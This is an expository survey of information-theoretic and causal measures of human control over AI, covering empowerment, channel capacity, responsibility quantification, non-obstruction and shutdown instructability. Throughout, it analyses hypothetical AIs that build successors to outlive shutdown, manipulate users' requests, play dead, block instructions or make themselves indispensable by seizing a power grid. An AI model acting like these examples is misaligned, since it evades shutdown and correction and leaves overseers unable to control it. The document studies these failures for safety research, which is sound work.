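Researchers have recently begun to ask whether generative models, which produce text or images on request, are controllable. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the input is what the user adds. *When control meets large language models* (2026) defines controllability over a set of examples, each pairing a starting text with a desired output. A model is k–ε controllable on that set if, for all but a fraction ε of the examples, some prompt of at most k tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce the desired output. The paper notes that this is hard to check in practice because the space of possible texts is so large and has so little structure.

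In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that for GPT-style language models and some image generators, every possible output has an input that produces it, so in theory reachability is perfect. They present this as a safety problem because the reachable outputs include harmful ones, and the person who finds the input may be an attacker. If anyone can steer a model to any output, the people responsible for the model do not control it.

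Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) test something closer to what ordinary users can achieve in *GenCtrl*. They draw many requests at random, run the model on each, and record a property of the output, such as how formal the text is. They ignore any range of results whose probability is below a threshold p. This excludes the twenty-letter string, because random requests would almost never contain it. Their first theorem gives the number of runs needed to find, with a chosen confidence, every range above the threshold. They then repeat the procedure from different opening conversations and count a result as controllable only if it can be reached from at least 90% of them.

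The tests used three small language models, with three or four billion parameters each. None of the models could produce text at every level of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, within five turns, even with feedback each turn on how far off it had been. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Results on one task did not reliably predict results on another. When asked for sentences with a particular average word length, Gemma3-4B could reach 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Yet Qwen3-4B was the only model that could reliably produce both even and odd numbers on request.

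Control over formality improved with model size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Without examples, however, even the largest model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Leading models are much larger, and Cheng and colleagues say their guarantees hold only for the set-up tested, so these figures don't establish limits on what current systems can do.

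The image models show most clearly that an outcome can be reachable even when a system doesn't reliably follow requests for it. FLUX-s and SDXL could produce every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the level users requested and the level they got was below 0.1. This is worse than the inverter, whose correlation would be −1, because a person who noticed the inverter's pattern could get what they wanted by asking for the opposite, while the image models have almost no pattern to learn.

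The same method could check whether instructions can stop an agent's project, including any successors. With two possible outcomes (stopped or not), p = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires 72 runs. If the project never stopped in any of them, we could conclude that such instructions stop it less than 5% of the time, if ever. But finding that "stopped" is reachable would not show that the agent reliably obeys. If half the instructions were "stop" and the agent obeyed one in five of those, the project would stop in 10% of runs, and "stopped" would count as reachable, just as it would for an agent that always obeyed.

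## How much of the outcome does the human choice determine?

The reachability test gives the same result for an agent that obeys one "stop" in five as for one that always obeys, so we also need to measure how much the outcome depends on the person's choice. Information theory lets us do this by treating the choice as the message sent and the outcome as the message received, then measuring how much information gets through.

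### Dependence in bits

The basic quantity is entropy, which is our uncertainty about something before we find out what it is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x, and from now on H stands for entropy rather than for the person's instruction. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

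Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once we know X. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

With the obedient system, the project is equally likely to stop or continue, so we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the instruction removes all of it, so the mutual information between the instruction and the outcome is 1 bit.

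The preference-reader also stops the project half the time. When the person says "stop", they want the project stopped nine times in ten, so the AI stops it nine times in ten. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Yet the preference-reader ignores instructions. If someone made the person say "stop" or "continue" regardless of what they wanted, the project would stop half the time in either case. The mutual information is above zero only because what the person wants influences both what they say and what the AI does.

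An AI that follows instructions but mishears one in ten at random would produce a log just like the preference-reader's. The project would do what the person said on 90 of 100 occasions, and the mutual information would again be 0.53 bits. Only an intervention can distinguish the two systems. If someone made the person say "stop", this AI would stop the project 90% of the time.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, point out that mutual information is the same whichever variable we start from, so it can't show which one influences the other. Channel capacity can:

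C = max I(X;Y), taken over all probability distributions for X

As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, we have to set X by intervention and see how Y responds. The capacity is the most information that any mix of inputs gets through. The capacity from the instruction to the project is 0 for the preference-reader and 0.53 bits for the AI that mishears. It is about 0.11 bits for the agent that obeys one "stop" in five and never stops otherwise, compared with 1 bit for an agent that always obeys.

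Capacity depends on what the person could say, however rarely they say it. Under the persuader they say "continue" 95 times in 100, so we can nearly always guess what will happen to the project. The outcome's entropy is only 0.29 bits, and the instruction accounts for all of it, so the mutual information at these frequencies is also 0.29 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, because the project would stop whenever the person said "stop", and the capacity calculation can assume they say it half the time.

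| System | Instruction and project, as observed | Capacity from instruction to project | Wants and project, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Successor-builder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference-reader | 0.53 bits | 0 | 1 bit |
| Persuader | 0.29 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Blocker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverter | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

The successor-builder and the blocker get 0 throughout, since the project continues whatever anyone wants or says. The persuader has full capacity, but we can't infer anything about what the person wanted from what happens to the project. The inverter gives the person the opposite of what they want nine times in ten, but it scores the same as the obedient system in every column because bits measure how closely one thing depends on another, regardless of direction.

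### Counting options

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a motive that would be useful to animals and robots whatever their goals. Sugar lets a bacterium reach more places and money lets a person do more things, so both give the agent more influence over what happens to it. The researchers defined *empowerment* as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors register some number of steps later.

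If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which an agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In an open area, the agent can reach any of five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. At a dead end it still has five actions, but walls block three of the moves, so it can reach only two squares and its empowerment is 1 bit.

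Empowerment combines controllability with observability because the channel ends at the agent's own sensors. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the effect, that control adds nothing to your empowerment.

Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can observe, which is a weakness when the agent is a person supervising an AI. Suppose the person can see only a status light, which goes out when the AI shuts down, and the AI has built a successor that will continue its project. Saying "stop" turns off the light and saying "continue" keeps it on, so the person's empowerment is 1 bit, although the project continues either way. Getting the right answer of 0 requires measuring the effect on the project itself.

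Even with the right endpoint, capacity counts influence over things nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare two ways an AI could assist someone who has one of four goals and three turns to achieve it:

- The AI blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any one of seven useless switches each turn. They have eight options per turn, counting doing nothing, so their empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits.
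- The AI freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals. They can reach one of four goals on one of three turns, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits.

By this measure the person is better off with the switches. Adding more switches widens the gap without limit.

The information between the person's *goal* and what happens, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation, is 0 with the switches and 2 bits when the person can reach the goals, as the last column of the table shows. But it has the same problem with the inverter, because it doesn't measure whether people get the goal they pursue. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, 90% of the time a device achieves whichever of two goals the person is pursuing, and otherwise it fails in a way that gives no clue to the goal, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the device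 so that pursuing either goal produces the other, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to 0.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation can never exceed empowerment if the AI has no access to the person's goal, because the goal can then affect the world only through that person's actions. The preference-reader breaks this assumption, so it doesn't contradict the proof, even though it has 1 bit of mutual information between wants and project and zero capacity from instruction to project. If an AI can read what people want, outcomes can follow their wants closely even when nothing they say or do has any effect.

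The two measures can disagree even without useless switches or crossed wires. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same situation best in only 57.8% of 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 possible situations.

### Can people change the AI's policy?

Someone who can rewrite an AI's policy controls what it will do on many later occasions as well as this one. A measure called policy-modification corrigibility adapts empowerment to this kind of control. It is the largest possible mutual information between the person's policy now and the AI's policy at some later time n:

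max I(human policy now; AI policy at time n)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies the person could think of and carry out. The score is high if different human policies would leave the AI with different policies, and 0 if the AI would end up with the same policy whichever one the person chose. An AI whose fixed policy is to follow every instruction also scores 0 unless somebody can reprogram it, because instructions change its behaviour without changing its policy.

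In a toy example, a person and an AI influence whether the walls of a room are red or blue. The person can attempt a colour, insist on a colour, or type a new policy for the AI into a correction terminal. The AI can do nothing, switch the terminal on or off, or push for a colour in one of three ways:

- Persuasion defeats an attempt but not insistence.
- Manipulation has a set chance of producing the AI's colour whatever the person does, and of cancelling any change they make to its policy.
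- Force always produces the AI's colour and always cancels the change.

Suppose the terminal offers four new policies and the person has one turn to use it. If the AI does nothing, the person can install any of the four, so the score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the AI uses manipulation that works half the time, the old policy stays in place in those cases and the score falls to 1 bit. If the manipulation works 90% of the time, the score is 0.2 bits, and if the AI uses force, it is 0. Persuasion leaves the score at 2 bits, since the person can still use the terminal.

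The proposal lists several of its own gaps. The score would still be 2 bits if the four policies differed only in situations that never arise, or if the AI adopted the opposite of whatever policy the person typed in. The measure also ignores any harm that comes with a correction, so an AI could get the full score even if it killed the person just before making the change they had asked for.

*tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* describes two further problems. The measure would assign enormous influence to someone locked in a box with a computer that controls the AI's policy. Also, because the measure takes the maximum over every distribution of human policies, an AI could score well while responding only to policies that nobody would adopt, such as entering a torture chamber before making a request.

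tailcalled also considered what an AI would do if it had the score as its goal. A major change to its policy might stop it looking for more ways to let people change it, so it would have reason to start with changes that make no difference. The reply was that the measure was never meant as a solution to corrigibility, only as a way to capture one part of it. That answers the worry about incentives, but the locked box and the unusable policies are also problems for someone who only wants to measure.

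tailcalled's last objection was that an AI's policy is a long way from its effects, and the successor-builder shows why this matters. Suppose it lets the person install any of four policies in the first AI. The score is 2 bits, although the successor finishes the project under all four, because the measure stops at the policy of the AI that the person can reach.

### The human share of a joint decision

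In many workplaces a system makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much of the result is due to the person. They rejected the formula 1/(k + 1) because it judges a single case after the fact, whereas a designer needs to know the human's average contribution over everything that might happen. Their measure is

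Resp(Z) = H(Z|A) / H(Z)

where Z is the action finally taken and A is everything the automation does, including what it senses, how it analyses that and which action it selects. The ratio is the fraction of our uncertainty about the result that remains once we know all about the automation. It is 0 if the automation settles the result and 1 if the result is independent of it.

Suppose an aid answers yes or no equally often. A person passes on its answers but, one time in ten at random, gives the opposite. The final answer is yes half the time, so its entropy, H(Z), is 1 bit. If we know the aid's answer, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the person's share is 47%.

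That figure seems high for someone who changed one answer in ten and had no information that the aid lacked. It is high partly because entropy rises steeply as reversals increase from zero. A person who reverses one answer in a hundred gets 8%, and one who reverses half, which amounts to tossing a coin, gets 100%.

The larger problem is that the measure counts noise as contribution. Suppose the aid is right 99% of the time and a perfect supervisor corrects every mistake. The supervisor changes one answer in a hundred and scores 8%. The random overrider scores 47%, despite reducing accuracy from 99% to 89%. Douer and Meyer assume there is no noise inside the combined system, so they attribute to the human whatever the automation doesn't explain. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes such models as measuring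 how much the outcome depends on variability introduced by the human. That variability can come from lapses of attention as well as good judgement.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the information that flows from a person's actions to the results into two parts. One part reflects the person's goal, and the other comes from randomness in how they pursue it. Someone who overrides at random would have only the second part. But the split requires us to know the person's goal, and Douer and Meyer's formula does not.

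The score also depends on who acts last. If A includes the obedient system's action, that action determines whether the project stops, so the person scores 0 even though the system did what they said. With either the successor-builder or the blocker, the project always continues, so H(Z) is 0 and the ratio is undefined. The measure is therefore suitable for a person who reviews an AI's advice and has the final word, but not for one who gives an AI orders.

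Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon system that detects objects and classifies them as targets or non-targets, while a human operator makes the final decision. They describe the system and the operator each by a sensitivity, the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations. They also assume that the operator is rational, knows how good the system is, and overrides it only when their own information justifies it, which rules out random overriding.

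If the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 20%. At more than three times, it is close to 0. If they are equally sensitive, the share is 60–80% when both are poor, because the system's advice is of little use, and 40–60% when both are good. The share is the same whether the operator must approve each strike or strikes go ahead unless the operator cancels them, because the operator makes the same decision from the same information in both cases and the model leaves out time pressure. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop doesn't ensure that the human has much influence.

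A small share does not necessarily mean a lack of control. The operator can override the system every time, so by the but-for test they decide every strike. Their share is small because they rarely have good reason to disagree. An operator who could not override the system would have a share of 0, and so would one who could but never had reason to.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

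*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University who played factory inspectors. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and 40% of the items were defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A red or green light showed how an automated aid had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

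The first experiment had 60 participants. Half had a sensitivity of 1 because the lengths they saw overlapped heavily, and the rest had a sensitivity of 2.3. Everyone did 100 trials with an aid of sensitivity 1, which was right 69% of the time, and 100 with an aid of sensitivity 2.3, which was right 87% of the time. Only the last 50 trials with each aid counted as the test, so people had time to learn how good it was. Afterwards they answered questions about how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

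The second experiment had 30 participants, all with a sensitivity of 1, and two aids with a sensitivity of 2.3. One aid was set to match the participants' priorities. The other was set to put catching defects above almost everything else. It caught 99.6% of them but also flagged 65% of the good items, so only about half the items that got a red light were defective.

| Participants' sensitivity | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
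|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitivity 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Sensitivity 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | Sensitivity 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | Sensitivity 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | Sensitivity 2.3, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | Sensitivity 2.3, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, and the measured share had a correlation of 0.94 with how much people felt they had contributed. So the model is good at predicting in which conditions people will contribute more. But in both experiments, its prediction was wrong by more than 30 percentage points when people had poor information and a good aid that shared their priorities.

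In those cases people trusted their own judgement too much. Their combined sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, below the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better to copy the light. Most of their measured share was interference that made the decisions worse. This is a milder form of the random overrider's problem, and it means an organisation can't take a high measured share as a sign of good supervision.

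The last row of the table shows the effect of a conflict of priorities. The aid was as sensitive as the one in the row above, but it was set to avoid different mistakes, so a rational person would rely on it much less. People did so, and their share doubled. This suggests that a person with the final word has a larger share when an AI's priorities differ from theirs, if they notice the difference.

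People's sense of how much they contributed to an outcome is an unreliable guide to how much they did. In both experiments, this sense depended more on how good the aid seemed than on people's measured share. When an aid seemed better than it was, people could feel they had contributed little to decisions that were largely theirs.

### Judging a single decision

Entropy describes what happens over many occasions, so it can't show who was responsible for one bad decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems. The bank's chief executive resigned, and Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always be expected to resign when they ignore a warning and things go wrong.

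For repeated decisions, they calculate the same ratio from past records. For a single decision, they add two measures. The first is the human's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the situation, based on the system's information alone, the human's alone, and the best possible combination of both. The closer the combined estimate is to the human's, the higher the human's share. The second measure is how reasonable the chosen action was given the combined estimate. The best action scores 1, and other actions score lower the further they fall short of it.

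In their example, a real signal is present 20% of the time. The system reports a signal, but the human's reading strongly suggests there isn't one. The probability of a signal is 72% given the system's report alone, 1% given the human's reading alone, and 8% given both. The human therefore supplied most of the information, and the formula gives the human a 79% share, even though the system is more sensitive.

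The human ignores the system and reports no signal, but there is one. A correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. With an estimated 8% chance of a signal, the expected score is 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4 points for following the system's report and 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6 points for ignoring it. The decision therefore scores 1 for reasonableness, even though the human missed the signal.

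The two scores measure something different from the but-for test. The human's decision was a but-for cause of the missed signal, since they would have caught it by following the system, yet the decision was entirely reasonable. But both scores depend on how the human *should* have combined the information, so someone who ignored the system out of habit, without looking at their own reading, would get the same scores of 79% and 1.

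### Measuring human contributions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now face the same difficulties with writing and research done with AI. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) examines a score for the human contribution to AI-assisted text, based on how much the human's input raises the probability that a language model assigns to the result. As with the random overrider, such a score rewards unpredictability whether or not it is valuable. It therefore gives too much credit for rare strings that the AI can simply copy. A person who pasted a long serial number into a request might get more credit than one who supplied the main idea of an essay, if the model could have produced that idea unaided.

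*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which is about AI-assisted research in information theory, advises against dividing credit between humans and AI by percentage. A percentage has no stable meaning unless it is clear what it measures, such as time spent or amount of text. Contributions can also depend on each other. A human may simplify a problem so that an AI can prove an intermediate result, which the human then needs for the rest of the proof. The proof would fail if either contribution were missing, so each could be given full credit.

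A measure can exclude noise by scoring how useful the information in a decision is for getting the right answer. Random overrides can't raise this score, because they make the decisions less informative about the right answer. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses such a score for a task in which one of the clues was a flickering face. A score of 100% represents the improvement possible with all the available information. The AI's predictions provided about 65% of that improvement. People's decisions provided about 15% when they worked alone and 30% when they could see the AI's predictions.

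People did twice as well with the AI as without it, but their decisions still contained less than half the useful information in the predictions they saw. Seeing the predictions barely helped them use the clues they had been missing, though they got slightly better at using the flickering face.

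## Whether people can still reach their goals with the AI switched on

The inverter does the opposite of what people tell it, but it scores the same in bits as the obedient system. To tell them apart, we have to measure whether outcomes go the way the person wants. Attainable utility measures this as how well a person can expect to achieve a given goal, acting as they would if they had that goal.

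Suppose an outcome is worth 1 to the person if the project ends up as they want and 0 if it doesn't. With the obedient system, they give the instruction that matches their wishes 90% of the time. When they want the project stopped, the system stops it 90% of the time, so their attainable utility for stopping it is 0.9. With the persuader, they say "continue" 95% of the time whatever they want, so their attainable utility for stopping it is 0.05.

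| System | Goal: project stopped | Goal: project continued |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Successor-builder | 0 | 1 |
| Preference-reader | 1 | 1 |
| Persuader | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Blocker | 0 | 1 |
| Inverter | 0.1 | 0.1 |

These figures depend on the instructions this person would actually give, whereas controllability depends only on whether some input would work. For the AI that halts only when given a secret string of twenty letters, the attainable utility for stopping the project is almost 0. For the inverter, a person who had noticed that it inverts instructions would score 0.9 for both goals.

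To decide whether an AI gets in people's way, we also need something to compare these figures with. Carey and Everitt credit the idea of non-obstruction to Alexander Turner, who suggested in 2020 that it is an underlying reason for wanting AIs to be corrigible. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on leaves the person no worse able to achieve any of them:

V_P(on | pol(P), π) ≥ V_P(off | pol(P), π), for every goal P in the set

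Here pol(P) is the policy the person would follow if they had goal P, π is the AI's policy, and V_P is how well goal P turns out on average.

Suppose that without any AI the person could manage the project by hand and successfully continue or stop it, whichever they wanted, 70% of the time. The obedient system and the preference-reader then obstruct neither goal. The successor-builder, the blocker and the persuader help people who want the project to continue and obstruct people who want it stopped. The inverter obstructs everyone. These verdicts depend on what we assume people could do without the AI. If nobody could have stopped the project by hand, for instance, the successor-builder would not obstruct people who want it stopped.

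Someone also has to choose the set of goals. An AI that refuses to help with torture obstructs would-be torturers, and any AI that is switched on obstructs the goal of never switching one on. It is reasonable to leave such goals out, but then any claim that an AI is "non-obstructive" has to specify which goals it covers.

### One policy for many goals

Turner illustrated the idea with a small game. A person decides whether to switch on an AI. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs. The person can't get pancakes without the AI.

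Suppose the AI's policy is to choose pancakes. Anyone who likes pancakes best is better off with the AI on, and everyone else would have done better with it off. There are six ways to rank three outcomes, and pancakes come first in two of them, so the AI obstructs people with the other four rankings. If the AI chooses donuts instead, it obstructs people with the three rankings that put dogs above donuts, because they could have had dogs with the AI off. If it chooses dogs, it obstructs people with the three rankings that put donuts above dogs, so each of the three policies obstructs someone.

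The AI makes the same move whatever the person wants. Only the person's policy varies with their goal, so they would choose dogs or donuts depending on which they preferred. A fixed AI policy can therefore serve many goals only if it leaves the person some influence over the outcome. If the AI makes all three outcomes available and lets the person pick, they get their favorite of three outcomes with the AI on and their favorite of two with it off, so the AI leaves them no worse off under any of the six rankings.

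A person can influence the outcome without making a deliberate choice. The preference-reader also has one fixed policy ("do what the person wants"), and it serves both goals because its actions depend on the preferences it reads. But this only works if it reads them correctly. If it misreads them, the person can't fix the result by saying something different.

This gives even someone who cares only about results a reason to want corrigible AIs. Nobody can write down exactly what people want, so it is safer to build an AI that does no damage across a wide range of goals people might have, and letting people correct the AI is one way to get that. Still, an AI can have either property without the other. An AI that gave its owner a large sum of money and then switched itself off for good would be non-obstructive for most goals, though nobody ever had the chance to correct it. An AI that never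 resisted correction could be obstructive if it acted so fast that corrections came too late. Non-obstruction is also a weak requirement, since an AI that does nothing meets it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt made these ideas precise for one kind of instruction, a request to shut down. Their causal graph contains the path

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

As before, D1 and D2 are the AI's decisions before and after the person's request H, S records whether the AI and all its subagents have shut down, and U is how good the result is for the person. For H and S, 0 means shutdown, and for U it means a neutral result. An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

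1. Obedience, as defined earlier: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
2. Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would do better with it. In symbols, if E[U | what they know] < E[U under do(S = 0) | what they know], then H = 0. The AI has to ensure that this holds with probability 1.
3. Caution: E[U under do(S = 0)] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the AI down does the person no harm.

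A vigilant person may ask for shutdown more often than necessary. Someone who always asks is vigilant even if they know nothing about what the AI will do, but a person who knows more can stay vigilant with fewer unnecessary requests.

The running example in the paper is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of its users like talking to it and half don't. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who likes it and −1 to one who doesn't, and ending the conversation is worth 0. The chatbot can respect users, who then ask for what they want, or manipulate them, so that those who want to leave ask to continue and those who want to continue ask to stop. It then either obeys the request or inverts it by doing the opposite. Carey and Everitt discuss two of the four possible combinations, respect-obey and manipulate-invert, but working out all four is helpful.

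| Policy | User dislikes talking | User likes talking | Average U | Obedient? | Vigilant user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | Ends (0) | Continues (1) | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate-obey | Continues (−1) | Ends (0) | −1/2 | Yes | No |
| Respect-invert | Continues (−1) | Ends (0) | −1/2 | No | Yes |
| Manipulate-invert | Ends (0) | Continues (1) | 1/2 | No | Yes |

The manipulate-obey example shows why obedience must be paired with vigilance. The chatbot changes what users say and then does exactly what they say, so every user gets the wrong result.

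Manipulate-invert reverses the request twice, so every user gets the same result as under respect-obey. The users even count as vigilant, because the chatbot will end every unwanted conversation anyway and nobody needs to ask. The policy fails only on obedience, because the chatbot keeps talking under do(H = 0).

The conditions apply to an AI together with a particular person, so the same AI could meet them with a careful supervisor and fail them with a tired one. In our six test systems, the person mistakenly says "continue" on 5 occasions in 100 when they want the project stopped. With that person, even the obedient system isn't shutdown instructable, because the second condition allows no mistakes.

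The conditions also concern an AI's behaviour and its effects, whereas the original account of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues is partly about what the AI attempts. Carey and Everitt consider this an advantage because testers can check behaviour without looking inside the AI. However, the conditions allow some manipulation. In their example, an AI cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. If the person is better off overall, they have no reason to ask for shutdown even if they are vigilant, and the AI violates none of the three conditions.

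### Why the first two conditions amount to non-obstruction

Carey and Everitt define non-obstruction by comparing the AI running with the same AI shut down, rather than with a world where nobody switched it on. The AI passes if the person's expected utility is at least as high as it would be if the AI were shut down, or E[U] ≥ E[U under do(S = 0)]. They then change the person's values, and any behaviour that changes as a result, while keeping the AI's policy fixed. The AI is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if it passes after every one.

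The test considers only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that a person who was vigilant in some circumstances before the change is still vigilant in those circumstances afterwards. Without this restriction, almost no useful AI could pass, because we could always imagine a person who stops paying attention.

Their theorem is that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's suggestion, made in a comment on Turner's proposal, that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

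One half of the proof starts from an AI that meets both conditions and considers every situation the person might be in, described by what they know. In some situations, the person should expect a worse result if the AI runs than if it shuts down. Vigilance means that they ask for shutdown in all of these situations, and obedience means that the AI shuts down, so the result is the same as under shutdown. In every other situation, letting the AI run is at least as good as shutdown. Averaged over all situations, the AI therefore does at least as well as shutdown, which is what non-obstruction requires.

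This still works after the person's values change. They remain vigilant by assumption. The AI remains obedient because do(H = 0) sets the request directly, so it makes no difference why the person would have made it. (Adding caution makes the shutdown result at least 0 on average, so a shutdown instructable AI is never harmful on average.)

The other half of the proof takes an AI that fails one of the conditions and constructs a person whom it obstructs. Suppose an AI ignores one shutdown request in 1,000, and a person asks for shutdown on half of all days. The person gains 100 on each day they let the AI run and loses a large amount α each time it ignores a request, so they average 50 − 0.0005α per day. If α is more than 100,000, this average is below 0, the value of shutdown, so the AI obstructs them. They still count as vigilant, because asking for shutdown always does.

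If vigilance fails, there is some situation in which the person should ask for shutdown but doesn't, and the AI may keep running. Carey and Everitt give this person new values, under which the AI's running in such situations lowers the outcome's value by α. The person behaves as before, so they still don't ask, and a large enough α again makes the average value lower than under shutdown.

The conditions require certainty because the theorem covers people no matter how much they have to lose. For some of them, the guarantee would fail even at a failure rate of one in a billion. Requiring certainty seems right for a guarantee but too strict for comparing real systems, where a failure rate of one in a billion is better than one in ten.

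### Getting the right result without being asked

Constant supervision may be impractical, so Carey and Everitt also consider AIs that work out for themselves when to stop. An AI is "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever the person would do better with shutdown, whether or not they ask. Manipulate-invert and every shutdown instructable policy meet this definition. A shutdown aligned AI that is also cautious does no harm on average.

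But shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee non-obstruction. Suppose the chatbot's users change and now care only that it does as they say. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who asked for it and −1 to a user who asked to stop. Under manipulate-invert, half the users say "stop" and the chatbot continues, which scores −1. The other half say "continue" and it ends the conversation, which scores 0. The average is −1/2 using the scoring from Carey and Everitt's own example, although they give −1. Both values are below 0, so these users would do better if the chatbot shut down. They are also vigilant, since everyone who needed to say "stop" said it.

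The preference-reader seems open to the same complaint, since it overrides the person on the 10 occasions in 100 when they misspeak. An AI that read preferences perfectly would arguably avoid the complaint, because it would notice that this person wants it to follow instructions, and would follow them. But any real AI would have to rely on cues of some kind. The chatbot infers what users want from their distorted requests, and its rule for interpreting those requests is right only for the users it started with.

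A second theorem narrows the gap between the two standards. It applies to a cautious AI that doesn't always shut down and whose own decision determines whether it shuts down. It also assumes that whenever the person has asked for shutdown or isn't being vigilant, the AI can't rule out that shutdown would be better for them. Such an AI can be shutdown aligned only if it keeps the person vigilant and obeys the requests they actually make.

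Carey and Everitt find a similar weakness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to maximise a person's utility while learning what that utility is from the person's behaviour. In their example, the AI gains a little by manipulating an operator, which distorts the operator's report in one of two ways. If the AI knows which distortion applies, it can decode the report and do very well. If it guesses wrong, it does worse than if it had left the operator alone and obeyed, a policy that works equally well in both cases and requires no theory of how the operator's mind works.

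### Successors and indispensable AIs

The AI that builds a successor fails the obedience condition because S also covers subagents. The first AI stops when told to, but its successor keeps running, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) is 0. The definition allows an AI to build successors as long as they stop too.

In practice, someone has to find out what the AI has set up, including any remote subagents. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, model shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent can't leave once it enters. A modeller can stipulate that a state is safe only if the agent has created no remote subagents, though Gunter et al. concede that subagent creation may be hard to quantify. Their notion of shutdown is weaker than Carey and Everitt's because it lets an agent resist for a while, or influence the decision about whether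 to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

Using this weaker notion, Gunter and colleagues prove that good behaviour carries over to similar environments, with one exception. Suppose that in one environment every policy within ε of the best possible score reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best score takes fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead". An agent plays dead by going to a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can leave. Even an arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state and turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does. To someone watching only the first AI, the successor-builder looks much like an agent that plays dead.

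*Simplifying Corrigibility* takes the opposite approach to subagents. It would reduce corrigibility to one property, that the AI doesn't resist changes to its goals, because a designer can write other requirements, such as corrigible subagents, directly into the AI's utility function. That may make the design problem easier, but it makes the definition less useful for measuring control, since the AI that builds a successor would pass a test of that one property.

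The third condition, caution, requires that shutdown have a value of at least 0, which rules out an AI that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI has taken over a region's electricity network and runs it badly, an outcome worth −10 to the people who live there. Shutting it down would black out the region, an outcome worth −100, so a vigilant person doesn't ask for shutdown. The obedience and vigilance conditions are both met. The AI also passes Carey and Everitt's test of non-obstruction, since running it is better than shutting it down. It fails only the caution condition, because the value of shutdown is below 0.

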